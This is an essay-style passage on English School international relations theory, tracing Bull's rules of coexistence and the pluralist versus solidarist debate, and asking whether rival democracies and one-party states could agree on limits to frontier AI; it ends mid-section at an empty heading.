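# Rules of coexistence between rival states, and whether limits on frontier AI can be among them

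## International society and the kinds of rules it has

International society is a group of states that regard themselves as bound by common rules and help run common institutions, with no government above them. The idea is central to the English School, a loose circle of international relations scholars. Suganami (2010), in *The English School in a Nutshell*, places its early members in two overlapping groups: teachers at the London School of Economics, and members of the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, which brought academics and diplomats together from the late 1950s. They asked how states with no common ruler keep as much order as they do. Governments now face a similar question over artificial intelligence, because the states best placed to build the most powerful systems are rivals and disagree about what makes a government legitimate.

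### Order without a government

In the study of international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any government above states that could make and enforce law for them, rather than chaos, as in everyday English. The United Nations is not such a government. Its Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of the five permanent members can veto the decision, and the UN has no army of its own.

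Hedley Bull, an Australian who became the school's best-known writer and who also ran the British Foreign Office's arms control unit for a time, started from the ambiguity of the word "anarchy". *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966), a paper he first gave to the British Committee in July 1961, takes the dictionary's senses of the word (absence of rule, disorder, confusion) and examines whether absence of rule among states brings disorder and confusion. Among individuals it usually does. Thomas Hobbes had argued in the seventeenth century that people without a common power over them live in constant fear, since even the weakest can find a way to kill the strongest. Bull thought this argument did not carry over to states. As Suganami explains his reasoning, states are much more self-sufficient than individuals and much less vulnerable to physical attack, so they can survive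 tolerably well without the protection that a government gives its citizens.

This argument depends on a fact about states that could change. A country that a few nuclear warheads could destroy in an afternoon is more like Hobbes's frightened individual than eighteenth-century France was.

Suganami takes the school's explanation of how law can bind a sovereign state from Charles Manning and Alan James, two early members, who separated two meanings of sovereignty. In one, sovereignty is a quantity of legal freedom, and a state gives some of it up whenever it accepts a new obligation. In the other, sovereignty is the status of being constitutionally independent, meaning that the state has not become part of another state, and a state can sign any number of treaties and keep that status. So a government that rejects a limit on its AI research as a loss of sovereignty is right that it would lose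 some legal freedom, but the same is true of every treaty it has signed.

### When a system of states becomes a society

Bull gave the standard definition of international society in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He first defined an international system, which two or more states form when they have enough contact that each must take the other's behaviour into account. To form a society, in the wording that *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull* quotes, the states must also be "conscious of certain common interests and common values", "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules", and "share in the working of common institutions". Every international society is therefore also a system, but a system can exist without a society. The Ottoman Empire and the Christian powers of Europe fought, traded and made alliances for centuries before the Treaty of Paris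 of 1856 formally admitted the empire to the public law of Europe. They were plainly a system for much of that time, but how far they were also a society is disputed.

Much of the definition depends on what states believe about themselves, so applying it requires evidence of those beliefs. Bull looked at how states behave when they break a rule. A government that invades its neighbour usually claims self-defence or an invitation rather than announcing that the rule against invasion has lapsed. He applied a similar test to the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders spoke of each other as heretics but kept their embassies open, continued to recognise each other's sovereignty and stayed in the United Nations. Bull concluded that international society had shrunk in those years but had not disappeared.

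Realists, who explain international politics chiefly by power, find this too generous. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late twentieth century, granted that states obey most international law most of the time, but added that "strong states bend or break laws when they choose to". For Bull, law matters because states "so often judge it in their interests to conform to it", not because they put it above their interests. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concedes a good deal to the realists, since a rule that states keep out of interest may lapse when it no longer serves them. Tim Dunne, a historian of the school, reads Bull as claiming somewhat more, that states will keep the rules even when doing so harms interests that are not vital. On either reading, the hard cases are those in which a government thinks a vital interest is at stake, as it may well think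 about AI.

### Three goals and three sets of rules

Bull thought that any society, whether of people or of states, must to some degree secure three things: safety from violence, promises that members can rely on, and stable possession, so that what each member holds is not open to endless challenge. The list resembles the "minimum content" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who taught Bull at Oxford, thought every workable legal system must have.

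The goals are deliberately minimal and leave open who ought to own what and which promises are worth making. A village that farms its land in common and a village that sells it in lots have opposite ideas about property, but both need to settle who may use which field. Among states, the counterpart of property is territory and the right to govern the people who live on it. States that agree on nothing else about justice can still want these to be stable.

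A government that wants safety or reliable promises still needs rules to know what to do in a particular situation. *The Anarchical Society* sorts these rules into three sets.

The most basic rule is what Bull called the constitutional principle of world politics, that the members of international society are states. The world could instead have been organized as a single empire, or as a community of individuals with rights and duties across all of humanity. Membership of the United Nations, for example, is open only to states. A company cannot join even if it is richer than many members, nor can a province even if it has more people than most of them.

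Rules of coexistence are the rules states need to live side by side. Bull derived them from the three goals. To limit violence, states reserve the right to wage war to themselves and restrict the grounds for starting a war and the means of fighting it. To make promises reliable, they hold that a treaty binds those who have signed it. To stabilise possession, they respect one another's territory and stay out of one another's internal affairs.

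Rules of co-operation serve aims that states share beyond coexistence. A letter with a French stamp reaches an address in Japan because postal services have agreed to deliver one another's mail. France and Japan could live in peace without that agreement, and for most of history states had nothing like it. Bull counted some political and strategic aims among these shared aims, as well as economic and social ones, so a rule about weapons is not necessarily a rule of coexistence.

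For Bull, a rule could be a law, a moral principle, a custom, or a tacit understanding that nobody has written down. This makes his scheme useful when the subject is new and no treaty exists. He also held that rules have little effect unless somebody states, interprets, adapts and enforces them. In a society without a government, the states do this themselves through what he called institutions, by which he meant sets of habits and practices. He named five: international law, diplomacy, the balance of power, war, and the special role of the great powers.

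### The lawyers' version of the distinction

Thirteen years before Bull's book, the international lawyer Wolfgang Friedmann had divided international law in a similar way in *The Changing Structure of International Law* (1964). The Yale lawyers McDougal and Reisman summarise his thesis in a critical 1965 review. Classical international law took shape when governments saw conflict as the main way to serve the national interest, so it did little more than regulate conflict and keep a small number of states in existence. Friedmann called this the law of coexistence. Governments had since found that in many fields they served the national interest better by working together, and a law of co-operation was developing alongside the older law without replacing it.

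Friedmann further divided the law of co-operation into two parts. Seepersad's 2011 review for E-IR, a website on international relations, describes a universal part, which ideological divisions held back, and a regional part, for which the example was the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. This pattern suggests that co-operation goes furthest among states that already resemble one another but that states can coexist without any resemblance, which matters for any agreement between democracies and one-party states.

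Friedmann distinguished an older layer of law from a newer one, while Bull sorted rules by what states need them for. Under Bull's scheme, an entirely new rule could still be a rule of coexistence.

McDougal and Reisman thought Friedmann's categories were weak. In their view, the common interest behind his law of coexistence was little more than a stalemate, and he applied the label "co-operation" to a field only after states had built a noticeable number of institutions in it. If they are right, this is a serious fault, because such a label cannot be used to predict where agreement is possible. Bull's version is less open to the objection because one can ask, before any institution exists, whether states need a rule, although governments may disagree about what they need.

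The reviewers also pressed Friedmann on enforcement. He admitted that no effective system of sanctions backed the law of coexistence, but argued that the law was real because the major states recognised and observed it. Bull offers much the same kind of evidence for international society.

The word "coexistence" was itself in dispute at the time. Soviet leaders had made "peaceful coexistence" a slogan, and many people in the West suspected a trick. Friedmann answered that the phrase meant "nothing more or less than the continuation of the classical system"; McDougal and Reisman remarked that he seemed to take Soviet good faith for granted. The International Law Association, an international body of lawyers, had kept the legal aspects of peaceful coexistence on its agenda for eight years. *Co-existence Law Bows Out* reports that the association dropped the item at its Tokyo meeting in August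 1964 and renamed the committee in charge, putting "Security and Cooperation" in the title. Bull uses the term without this history, to refer to what any states need in order to live side by side.

### How much the members must share

Bull's definition of international society includes common values as well as common interests. Two governments can have a common interest in avoiding war while each thinks the other illegitimate, but common values seem to require them to agree about what is good.

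Bull was not consistent about including values in his definition of international society. When he and Adam Watson, a former diplomat, defined it again in 1984, they did not mention values. They wrote of states that had set up common rules and institutions "by dialogue and consent" and that "recognize their common interest in maintaining these arrangements". Buzan (2001), in *The English School*, calls this the classic definition.

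Other members of the school thought an international society needed more than this. Martin Wight, whose lectures had formed Bull's thinking, held that a states-system "will not come into being without a degree of cultural unity among its members". Buzan accepts that much of the record supports Wight, from the cities of classical Greece to early modern Europe, but thinks one can also argue that a common culture is not a necessary condition. Wight's claim is also about how such a society begins. A rule about AI would be added to a society that already has nearly two hundred members from every culture, so it may not require the cultural unity that Wight thought necessary to found one.

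*The Anarchical Society* has a more helpful passage on where the sense of common interest comes from. Bull says it may come from fear of unlimited violence, or from a calculation that others will accept restraints if one accepts them oneself. Or states may come to treat the three goals as worth having for their own sake, and at that point they share values as well as interests. A government can think peace and kept promises good in themselves and still reject everything its rival believes about elections, religion or property. The two governments then share some values but not a political morality, which is a set of beliefs about what makes government legitimate and what a society owes its people. Members of the school disagree about how far agreement has to go. Pluralists think that states should ask one another only for the minimum rules of living side by side, while solidarists think that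 states can share moral standards such as human rights and act together to enforce them.

### The question about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, read a contract and plan an experiment, unlike one that only recognises faces or plays chess. A system at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. Regime type means how a state is governed. For example, the United States is a liberal democracy, in which parties compete for office and courts protect individual rights, while China is a one-party state, in which a single party holds power and allows no rivals. Companies in these two countries build most frontier systems.

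Companies build frontier AI systems, which is awkward for a theory of a society whose members are states. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a reassessment of *The Anarchical Society*, warns that readers who take the book narrowly, as a study of international society, will find it hard to connect with much that has since become important in world politics. This difficulty is real for international limits on AI but probably manageable, because a government can license, inspect or forbid what a company does on its territory, and other governments will hold that government to account if it does not.

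A limit on frontier AI might cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a system, or ban a particular use, such as letting a system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The question is whether liberal democracies and one-party states can keep such limits with one another without a shared political morality. If states need a limit in order to live side by side, Bull's scheme gives some reason to think that they can keep it. If the limit is a rule of co-operation, Friedmann's observation about ideological divisions counts against this, and the limit's supporters would have to explain why this shared aim should fare better than others did.

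## The pluralist case for thin rules

Pluralism took its name from "The Grotian Conception of International Society", an essay that Bull published in 1966. In it, Bull presented two lawyers as disagreeing over whether states would stand together to enforce the law. Hugo Grotius, who published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625, represented the solidarist view that they would, and Lassa Oppenheim, whose textbook *International Law* came out in 1905, represented the pluralist view that they would not. Bull agreed with Oppenheim. He thought states could agree only for "certain minimum purposes", which did not include enforcing the law against a member that broke it.

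This test is narrower than the one most writers now use. Williams (2016), in *Pluralism, the English School and the Challenge of Normative Theory*, points out that "pluralism" and "solidarism" originally referred to estimates of how much law enforcement goes on among states, and that solidarism only later came to mean a commitment to universal human rights. A pluralist in the original sense could accept that a standard was widely shared and still doubt that states would act together on it.

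### What Oppenheim and Grotius disagreed about

Bull traced the disagreement through three matters: the just causes of war, the sources of international law, and the standing of individual human beings.

Grotius thought that law determines which wars a ruler may fight. Kingsbury's *A Grotian Tradition of Theory and Practice?* describes Grotius's book as an attempt to list every just ground for war, with war treated as the extension of a lawsuit. Oppenheim thought that states go to war for political as well as legal reasons, and that the same laws of war bind both sides whatever the cause. Williams's *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities* quotes Bull's statement of the pluralist position, that telling just wars from unjust ones is "a part of ethics" but "no part of international law".

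If one side in a war is enforcing the law and the other is breaking it, third states should not stay neutral, and a state that has promised to defend an ally must first decide whether the ally's cause is just. The side with the just cause may also feel entitled to fight with fewer restraints. A lawyer who takes Oppenheim's view cannot condemn a war of conquest as illegal, which is a serious drawback. But his view leaves room for neutrality, alliances that hold whatever the merits of the quarrel, and laws of war that both armies have some reason to obey.

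By 1966 the law had moved away from Oppenheim. The Covenant of the League of Nations and the UN Charter had both restricted the grounds for war. Bull counted them as a revival of Grotius but doubted that states would act on them. He later noted that international society had acquiesced when India annexed Goa in 1961, when Indonesia seized West Irian in 1962, and when India helped to create Bangladesh in 1971. He was not wholly consistent about this, though. Williams notes that *The Anarchical Society* gives war three positive roles, one of which is to enforce international law.

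Grotius's main source of law was natural law, meaning rules that any reasonable person can work out from human nature. Oppenheim's was consent, which a state gives expressly by signing a treaty and tacitly by going along with a custom. Bull again sided with Oppenheim. Kingsbury reports that Bull used "neo-Grotian" for twentieth-century lawyers who looked for new sources of law that would not require a state's consent. For example, the United States, Russia and China have never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. A pluralist says that the ban therefore does not bind them, while a neo-Grotian may say that a rule with such wide support binds every state.

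Grotius placed states within a larger society of all mankind, in which individuals have rights and duties of their own. Oppenheim thought that only states were members of international society, so individuals counted in international law only through their states. The contrast is less clear in Grotius's own writing. Kingsbury points out that Grotius denied subjects any general right to resist their ruler, even a tyrant, and that he had no closely defined concept of the state. Bull knew that Grotius was an imperfect solidarist and carefully qualified his attribution of solidarism to him.

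Bull called solidarism premature, a milder criticism than calling it wrong. He argued that if states proclaimed a right to intervene in the name of good conduct before they agreed on when to use it, individual states would use it as a pretext and respect for territory would suffer. He also thought the neo-Grotians were less modern than they supposed. Grotius wrote when people still found it natural to speak of a universal state, and he struggled to find terms for relations between separate ones. Bull wrote that Grotius's twentieth-century followers were moving "back towards" the model of domestic government.

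### Rules without a shared purpose

In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), the American political theorist Terry Nardin gave pluralism a more exact vocabulary, adapted from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Members of a purposive association join to pursue a shared aim. Members of a practical association may have no shared aim, but they share rules that restrict how each pursues its own. Drivers on the same road, for example, share a highway code even though they are going to different places.

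Nardin thought that international society as a whole could only be a practical association, though states form purposive ones inside it, such as OPEC, the oil exporters' group. When Qatar left OPEC in 2019, it gave up its share in managing the oil price, but its duties to respect foreign embassies and keep its treaties did not change.

Bull's scheme does not fit this vocabulary perfectly, because he derived the rules of coexistence from goals that all states have, and such goals look like shared purposes. But Nardin's distinction can probably accommodate them, since states can have the same goal without joining together to pursue it, just as drivers all want to arrive alive without having formed a group to promote safe arrivals.

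A more serious difficulty is that the distinction does little to determine what the rules should contain. A ban on torture restricts how a government may pursue its aims, just as a ban on invasion does, so it could also belong to a practical association. Nardin himself later defended humanitarian intervention by appealing to a morality common to all people. A pluralist therefore needs a further argument to get from practical association to non-intervention.

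Robert Jackson, a Canadian scholar, supplied much of that argument in *The Global Covenant* (2000), the fullest restatement of the pluralist view after the Cold War. He distinguished two kinds of norms that statesmen answer to. Procedural norms are the ground rules states have accepted with one another, such as equal sovereignty, territorial integrity and non-intervention. Prudential norms require leaders to foresee the harm their decisions may do and to avoid gambling with other people's lives. A government that tests a missile in international waters during a crisis may be within its legal rights and still act wrongly. Jackson considered prudence a moral virtue, and he blamed leaders who lacked it even when their motives were good.

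James Mayall, in *World Politics* (2000), was more concerned with progress. He saw the rules of international society as procedural, and thought such a society does not develop towards a goal as a political party or a church might. His scepticism owes something to his earlier work on nationalism. Most of the world's states won independence after 1945, usually inside borders drawn by a colonial power, and governments that had waited so long for sovereignty had reason to guard it. Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The English School in retrospect and prospect*, quote Buzan's judgement that Jackson and Mayall both opposed turning international society from a practical association into a purposive one.

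R. J. Vincent, who worked closely with Bull, wrote the standard study of nonintervention, the rule pluralists care about most. *Nonintervention and International Order* (1974) defines intervention as a discrete event in which coercive interference in another state's domestic affairs is aimed at the structure of authority there. A government that criticises its neighbour's elections has not intervened by this definition, nor has one that refuses to trade, unless the refusal is an attempt to coerce. The rule therefore forbids less than governments imply when they object to foreign criticism. Vincent later compared the pluralist's international society to an egg box, with states as the eggs it separates and cushions. By then he had begun to argue that states should also secure some basic human rights.

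### Four arguments for keeping the rules thin

These writers tend to treat several arguments as one. Separating them helps because they rest on different premises and fail in different ways.

Bull relied most on lasting moral disagreement. His first book, *The Control of the Arms Race*, says that "we create and do not discover" moral criteria, and that each society's criteria express its own way of life. In a 1979 review that Williams quotes, he denied that any rules are valid "independently of human will". If he is right, a rule based on one society's morality gives other societies no reason to obey it, so common rules need another basis.

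The pluralist case for thin rules doesn't need the premise that every moral criterion is parochial. If that were true, the beliefs that order matters and that societies should tolerate one another would be parochial too, and the pluralist would have no grounds for recommending pluralism. It is enough to assume that even if there are moral truths, governments will not agree on them in any period that matters for policy. This weaker premise is much easier to defend, but it makes the case for thin rules provisional.

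The argument also has an old reply. Kingsbury draws on the historian Richard Tuck, who read Grotius as answering sceptics such as Montaigne. They had concluded from the variety of customs around the world that there were no common moral beliefs to build on. Grotius started from self-preservation, which even a sceptic granted, since nobody seriously blames a person for trying to stay alive, and built a short list of rights and duties on it. Bull's three goals of safety, kept promises and stable possession are similar. But if disagreement leaves a core that everyone accepts, its size is an open question. Solidarists say that it now includes revulsion at genocide, and Bull's premise about ways of life does not show that they are wrong.

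A second argument holds that diverse ways of life are good in themselves, and that sovereignty protects them by stopping powerful states from making everyone else resemble them. This argument is hard to combine with Bull's scepticism because it makes a universal moral claim. It also assumes that state borders separate the different ways of life. Williams, in *Pluralism, solidarism and the emergence of world society in English School theory*, gives reasons to doubt this. Indigenous peoples, diasporas and religious communities differ from neighbours within the same state, and some live under governments that want them to disappear.

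Williams borrows the phrase "Westphalian deferral" from David Blaney and Naeem Inayatullah, who use it for the European settlement of 1648. Europe had been fighting over religion, and on their reading the settlement left each ruler to deal at home with the unresolved question of how people of different faiths could live together. Sovereignty protected a Protestant state from Catholic neighbours, but it did much less to protect a Protestant living in a Catholic state. So the value of diversity supports thin rules only if outside interference would destroy more diversity than governments destroy within their own borders. That may well be true when a great power sets out to remake a small country, but it is not true everywhere.

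Pluralists can argue from the danger of war without relying on a theory of morality. If states may act on how their rivals govern themselves, they have more to fight about, and a war between great powers would do more harm to human beings than almost any abuse it was meant to stop. Jackson wrote that, if it came to a choice, the stability of international society, and above all the unity of the great powers, mattered far more than protecting minorities in Yugoslavia. Someone who is certain that human rights are universal could accept this, provided that two empirical premises hold: that weakening non-intervention makes war more likely, and that the expected harm outweighs the good.

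The record since then is mixed. NATO fought Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without UN authorisation, and no war with Russia followed. But Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the sort of pretext Bull had warned about in 1966. Russia might have annexed Crimea anyway and found another justification. The argument also protects strong oppressors better than weak ones, because the risk of a great war is high when the offending government has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally and low when it has neither. Still, it is the hardest of the four arguments to answer as a case for restraint between the strongest states.

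The last argument is from consent. A state is bound only by the rules it has accepted, and most states have accepted little beyond the rules of coexistence, so the rules are thin. This assumes that consent is what makes a rule binding, which Martin Wight did not accept. Kingsbury reports that Wight asked why agreements must be kept at all, and thought the deepest answer was ethical, because another agreement could not supply the reason. Bull could reply that no society works unless its members keep their promises. This is a good reply, but in making it he would concede that at least one rule does not rest on consent.

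Consent also does not guarantee thin rules, because states can agree to demanding ones. China ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988 and the United States in 1994, and that treaty governs what officials do to people in their own police stations. The argument rules out imposing a standard on a state that has refused it. It would allow a limit on frontier AI that both governments had signed, however intrusive the limit was.

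### Agreeing on little and being asked for little

The pluralist case combines an empirical claim, that states with different values agree on little, with a normative one, that other states should ask little of them. Williams (2016) complains that pluralists in the English School argue for the empirical claim at length and rarely for the normative one. They describe how states came to agree on a few norms despite their differences, observe that the agreement is fragile, and conclude that nobody should strain it. Kingsbury records a similar complaint about *The Anarchical Society*, where Bull mostly derived norms from practice, presumed that states had consented to them, and reported them as facts.

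The gap matters because asking for more sometimes changes what states agree on. When Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, most other slave-trading powers saw no reason to follow. British governments spent the next half-century pressing them with treaties, money and at times the navy. A pluralist in 1807 would have been right that states disagreed about the slave trade, but that disagreement alone did not show that Britain should drop the subject. A pluralist could fairly add that Britain's methods were forceful, and that only the state with the world's strongest navy could have used them.

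The complaint is partly fair. It applies to the argument from diversity because, as Williams says, pluralists have assessed what follows from the existence of diverse states without defending the value of diversity itself. It has less force against the argument from war, which is already normative. If a demand is too dangerous to make, that is a reason not to make it, whether or not diversity is valuable. However, this argument supports thin rules only while the danger lasts.

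The empirical claim is also open to doubt. Wilson and colleagues cite Buzan's view that international society still has a pluralist framework but already contains substantial elements of solidarism in economic rules, environmental protection and human rights. Keating (2016), in *Pluralism and International Society*, makes the same point about trade, where the World Trade Organization administers a large body of detailed rules, but adds that member governments regularly ask for exemptions or put local interests first. States seem to agree on a good deal more than Bull expected in 1966, but to follow the agreed rules unevenly.

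Andrew Hurrell, another member of the school, concluded in 2007 that pluralism was no longer tenable as a moral position, though it might still help to explain how non-liberal states behave. Williams would rather repair it by having pluralists start from communities of every kind and look at the rules from the position of those with the least power, as the historians of "subaltern studies" did for colonial India. This would give pluralism a real defence of diversity, but it would also extend the theory far beyond relations between governments. The older version remains the relevant one for what two rival governments can agree to.

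### Whether thin rules shelter tyrants

Critics usually object that pluralism protects governments from outsiders even when the people they govern may be unable to protect themselves. Pluralists find Cambodia the hardest case. More than a million and a half people died under the Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1979. When Vietnam invaded and drove the regime out, many states condemned the invasion as a breach of sovereignty, and for years afterwards the UN General Assembly let the ousted government keep Cambodia's seat.

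Pluralists reply by asking who would enforce shared standards. Keating argues that the demand for such standards usually comes from dominant powers, which can ignore them when it suits them. In Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011, he writes, the intervening states kept their own risk and cost as low as possible and gave no thought to the population's longer-term needs. He compares this with the late nineteenth century, when European governments required other peoples to meet a "standard of civilisation" full of racial bias before treating them as equals. Vincent still felt this worry after he had taken up human rights. Keating quotes Jennifer Welsh, who says that Vincent could not in the end accept letting the strong, who were "untrusted and untrustworthy", impose their own idea of justice.

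The shared standard does not have to be liberal, either. Wilson and colleagues mention Hurrell's example of a reactionary form of solidarism, the Holy Alliance, which the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed in 1815. In 1821 Austrian troops put down a constitutional government in Naples with the approval of Russia and Prussia. The three monarchs shared a political morality and enforced it together, and a rule of non-intervention would have protected the Neapolitan liberals.

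This is a strong reply to the idea that powerful states should enforce justice at their own discretion, but it is weaker against a rule that lets them act only through a body whose members have different interests, such as the UN Security Council. It also does not resolve the case of Cambodia. Vietnam had its own reasons for invading and kept troops there for ten years, so it was the kind of self-interested enforcer that pluralists distrust, but its invasion ended the killing. A consistent pluralist has to say that a general permission to invade would cause more deaths in total than the rule against it does, and nobody has shown this to be true. Pluralists can fairly add that non-intervention, as Vincent defined it, leaves other governments free to condemn a tyrant, take in refugees and stop sending aid.

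### Deep pluralism

Bull wrote when two superpowers dominated international politics, and Jackson when the United States had no equal. In *The Making of Global International Relations* (2019), Amitav Acharya and Barry Buzan try to describe the world after Western dominance, which they call deep pluralism. In it, several centres share power, wealth and cultural authority, and no state can lead the rest, but trade and common problems still tie them all closely together. Bull used "pluralism" for a view about rules, whereas deep pluralism is primarily a condition of the world, to which states can respond well or badly.

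Acharya and Buzan distinguish two responses to the new condition. In contested pluralism, leading states resist it. A declining power may refuse to give up its privileges, or rivals may deny each other the status each thinks it deserves. In embedded pluralism, leading states tolerate their differences of culture and ideology, and to some extent respect them as the basis for coexistence. They are then better placed to work on problems that affect them all, such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons.

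Keating offers some evidence that the embedded form is possible. He thinks, based on their conduct in the Security Council and the World Trade Organization, that China, India and Brazil want an order compatible with a pluralist international society, even where they disagree with Western states about substantive values. Relations between the United States and China in the 2020s look closer to the contested form. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips since October 2022, and Beijing describes such measures as an attempt to hold it down.

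The embedded form is demanding because it requires governments to respect a rival's political system, not just tolerate it. It depends on something like the argument from diversity, which liberal democracies in particular may be unable to accept when the rival is a one-party state. Contested pluralism can still rely on the argument from the danger of war, which requires only that each government fear the consequences of having no rule more than it resents the terms of the proposed one.

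## The solidarist case for shared moral standards

Pluralists who defend thin rules by pointing to the danger of war are ultimately concerned about the people a great war would kill. Solidarists share this concern and conclude from it that a government's claim to be left alone depends on how it treats people. They also argue that states have come to share standards for the treatment of human beings and can act together to uphold them. This second claim is historical, and the moral claim could be right even if it were wrong.

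### From Grotius to Lauterpacht

Grotius denied subjects a general right to resist their ruler, but he thought outsiders may fight for them when a tyrant commits atrocities that no just person could approve. He reasoned that the bar on rebellion applied to the subjects personally and did not make their cause unjust. It therefore did not follow that "others may not take up arms for them", as he wrote in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*.

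Many writers trace humanitarian intervention to this passage, meaning the use of military force, without a government's consent, to end grave abuses on its territory. The historian Renée Jeffery, whom Williams cites, thinks they are wrong to trace it there. Williams also draws on Edward Keene, who points out that Grotius wrote at length about relations between European powers and the peoples they colonised. Grotius had worked as a lawyer for the Dutch East India Company, and a broad right to punish wrongdoers abroad was useful to such a company.

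Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge lawyer who helped the British prosecution at Nuremberg, revived Grotius's concern for individuals in "The Grotian Tradition in International Law" (1946). The Nazis had murdered most of his family in Poland. He edited later editions of Oppenheim's textbook but rejected its view that individuals counted in international law only through their states.

Lauterpacht argued that states consist of individual human beings, so the individual is the "ultimate unit of all law" (Cutler 1991). He concluded that the same rules of conduct should apply to states and to individuals, without likening the state to a giant person. On this view, a person may refuse to fight in an unjust war, and a state may intervene when another government violates the rights of individuals. The Nuremberg judges reasoned similarly in 1946, when they held that men, not abstract entities, commit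 crimes against international law.

But Grotius and Lauterpacht both relied on natural law. Cutler argues that Wight and Bull kept the idea of an international society without basing it on natural law. A government that does not believe in natural law needs some other reason to accept that individuals have rights, and Vincent tried to provide one.

### A right to life

In *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986), Vincent looked for a right that governments of every kind could accept. He settled on the right to life, and took much of his argument from the philosopher Henry Shue. Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) calls a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. A prisoner whom the guards may kill at will cannot use a right to free speech, and neither can someone who is starving. The right to life therefore covers subsistence as well as safety from violence. Vincent thought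 the society of states should deal with hunger first.

Shue attached three duties to every basic right: to avoid depriving people of what it protects, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to help those who have already lost it. Only the duty to protect could require military force, and it rarely would. Vincent reserved armed intervention for extraordinary oppression. He wanted every society to meet a minimum standard and to be free beyond that to arrange itself as it liked.

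This is a good answer to the pluralist argument from moral disagreement. A liberal democracy and a one-party state disagree about elections, but neither claims that a government may starve its people. Vincent's floor probably exists as a shared belief, but the United States and China have not accepted the same legal duties to maintain it. The UN covenant on civil and political rights covers safety from killing, and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights covers freedom from hunger. Both countries have signed both covenants, but the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

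### Wheeler's tests and the invasion of Cambodia

Vincent said little about how to tell when oppression is bad enough to justify a war. Wheeler (2000), in *Saving Strangers*, adapted four tests from the just war tradition, a long line of religious and secular thought about when war is right. There must be a supreme humanitarian emergency, force must be the last resort, the harm it does must be in proportion to the harm it prevents, and using force must be very likely to help the people in danger.

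Routine human rights abuses do not meet the first test. Wheeler called an emergency supreme only when, in words quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the only hope of saving lives depends on outsiders coming to the rescue". Other writers, including Vincent, had spoken of crimes that shock the conscience. *Pourquoi intervenir* (2012), a French article on just cause, repeats the philosopher Peter Singer's objection that atheism, mixed bathing and sex between people of different races have also shocked the conscience of mankind. Wheeler's version is better because it depends on whether lives are in danger and whether there is another way to save them, rather than on feelings. It does not specify how many lives must be at risk.

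Wheeler (2003) argues in *Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention and International Law* that an intervention with no humanitarian motive can still meet the minimum, provided that the intervener's other reasons do not undermine a good humanitarian result.

Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which began on 25 December 1978, shows how much depends on this concession. There was clearly an emergency. In July 1977, an American diplomat who had spent months interviewing refugees on the Thai border testified to a congressional committee about life under the Khmer Rouge.

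It is harder to judge whether Vietnam used force as a last resort. Vietnam had proposed a supervised border zone in February 1978, and the Khmer Rouge had refused, but the proposal was meant to stop raids on Vietnamese villages, not the killings inside Cambodia. It is also hard to name a peaceful measure that would have stopped those killings, since the regime had cut the country off from almost everyone except its ally China.

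During Vietnam's ten-year occupation, the war against the remaining Khmer Rouge killed many more people. Those deaths still look proportionate given how fast the regime had been killing people. The outcome is less clear, because the mass killing ended but Leifer, in *Vietnam's intervention in Kampuchea*, describes Vietnam's army as carrying a new government into the country "almost literally in their saddlebags". The long occupation, which looks like the worst part of the case, quite possibly prevented the return of the Khmer Rouge, who had regrouped along the Thai border with Chinese arms.

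Vietnam's motive for invading Cambodia was plainly not humanitarian. *Why Vietnam Invaded Cambodia* treats the invasion as a turning point in the only extended war between two communist regimes. The invasion probably still passes Wheeler's tests, though last resort is the one it meets least clearly.

Governments at the time did not judge Vietnam's intervention in Cambodia by anything like these tests. Hannay (2001), a former British ambassador to the UN, remarks in *Books*, a review of Wheeler's study, that Vietnam could quite reasonably have presented its purposes as primarily humanitarian. Instead it claimed self-defence and said that Cambodians had overthrown the regime themselves. By Bull's method of looking at the excuses states offer, Vietnam's choice of justification is good evidence that states in 1979 did not recognise a right of humanitarian intervention.

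### Bull's later lectures

Bull moved closer to the solidarists towards the end of his life. In *Justice in international relations* (Bull, 1984), the text of his October 1983 Hagey Lectures, he wrote of "the growth of a cosmopolitan moral awareness". In the passages that Williams quotes, Bull also denied that sovereign states have natural or inherent rights. He now thought that Western democracies had a responsibility to defend and extend the rights of individuals around the world.

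His reason for this was unusual. He was still sceptical of universal moral truths, but argued that liberalism itself required liberals to support human rights everywhere: "Our own moral premise requires it." He also warned liberals not to assume that their ideas would command general assent. The argument in the lectures therefore gives a liberal government a reason to support human rights everywhere, but gives a one-party state no reason to do so. This makes the lectures solidarist about the duties of liberals but still fairly pluralist about what states share.

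Wheeler and Dunne (1996), in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will*, read the lectures as a sign that Bull was dissatisfied with his own theory. On their account, he had come to see that his idea of international society only partly escaped the moral poverty of the British historian E. H. Carr's realism. He sketched a more solidarist theory in response, but his own realism kept him from developing a convincing one.

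*Bull's Political Vision* disputes the idea that Bull expanded his vision only in the 1980s. *The Anarchical Society* (1977) already placed international society within a wider "world political system" of companies, churches, movements and individuals, and Bull limited his judgement that states mattered most to "the present time". The two readings can be reconciled, since Bull could have left room for a view in 1977 and come to favour it by 1983.

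Bull also reconsidered intervention. In a book he edited in 1984, he tentatively suggested that intervention need not threaten international order if it expressed "the collective will of the society of states". Wheeler built much of his later work on this phrase. But it is hard to say who can declare such a will when the Security Council is divided.

### Solidarism as a matter of degree

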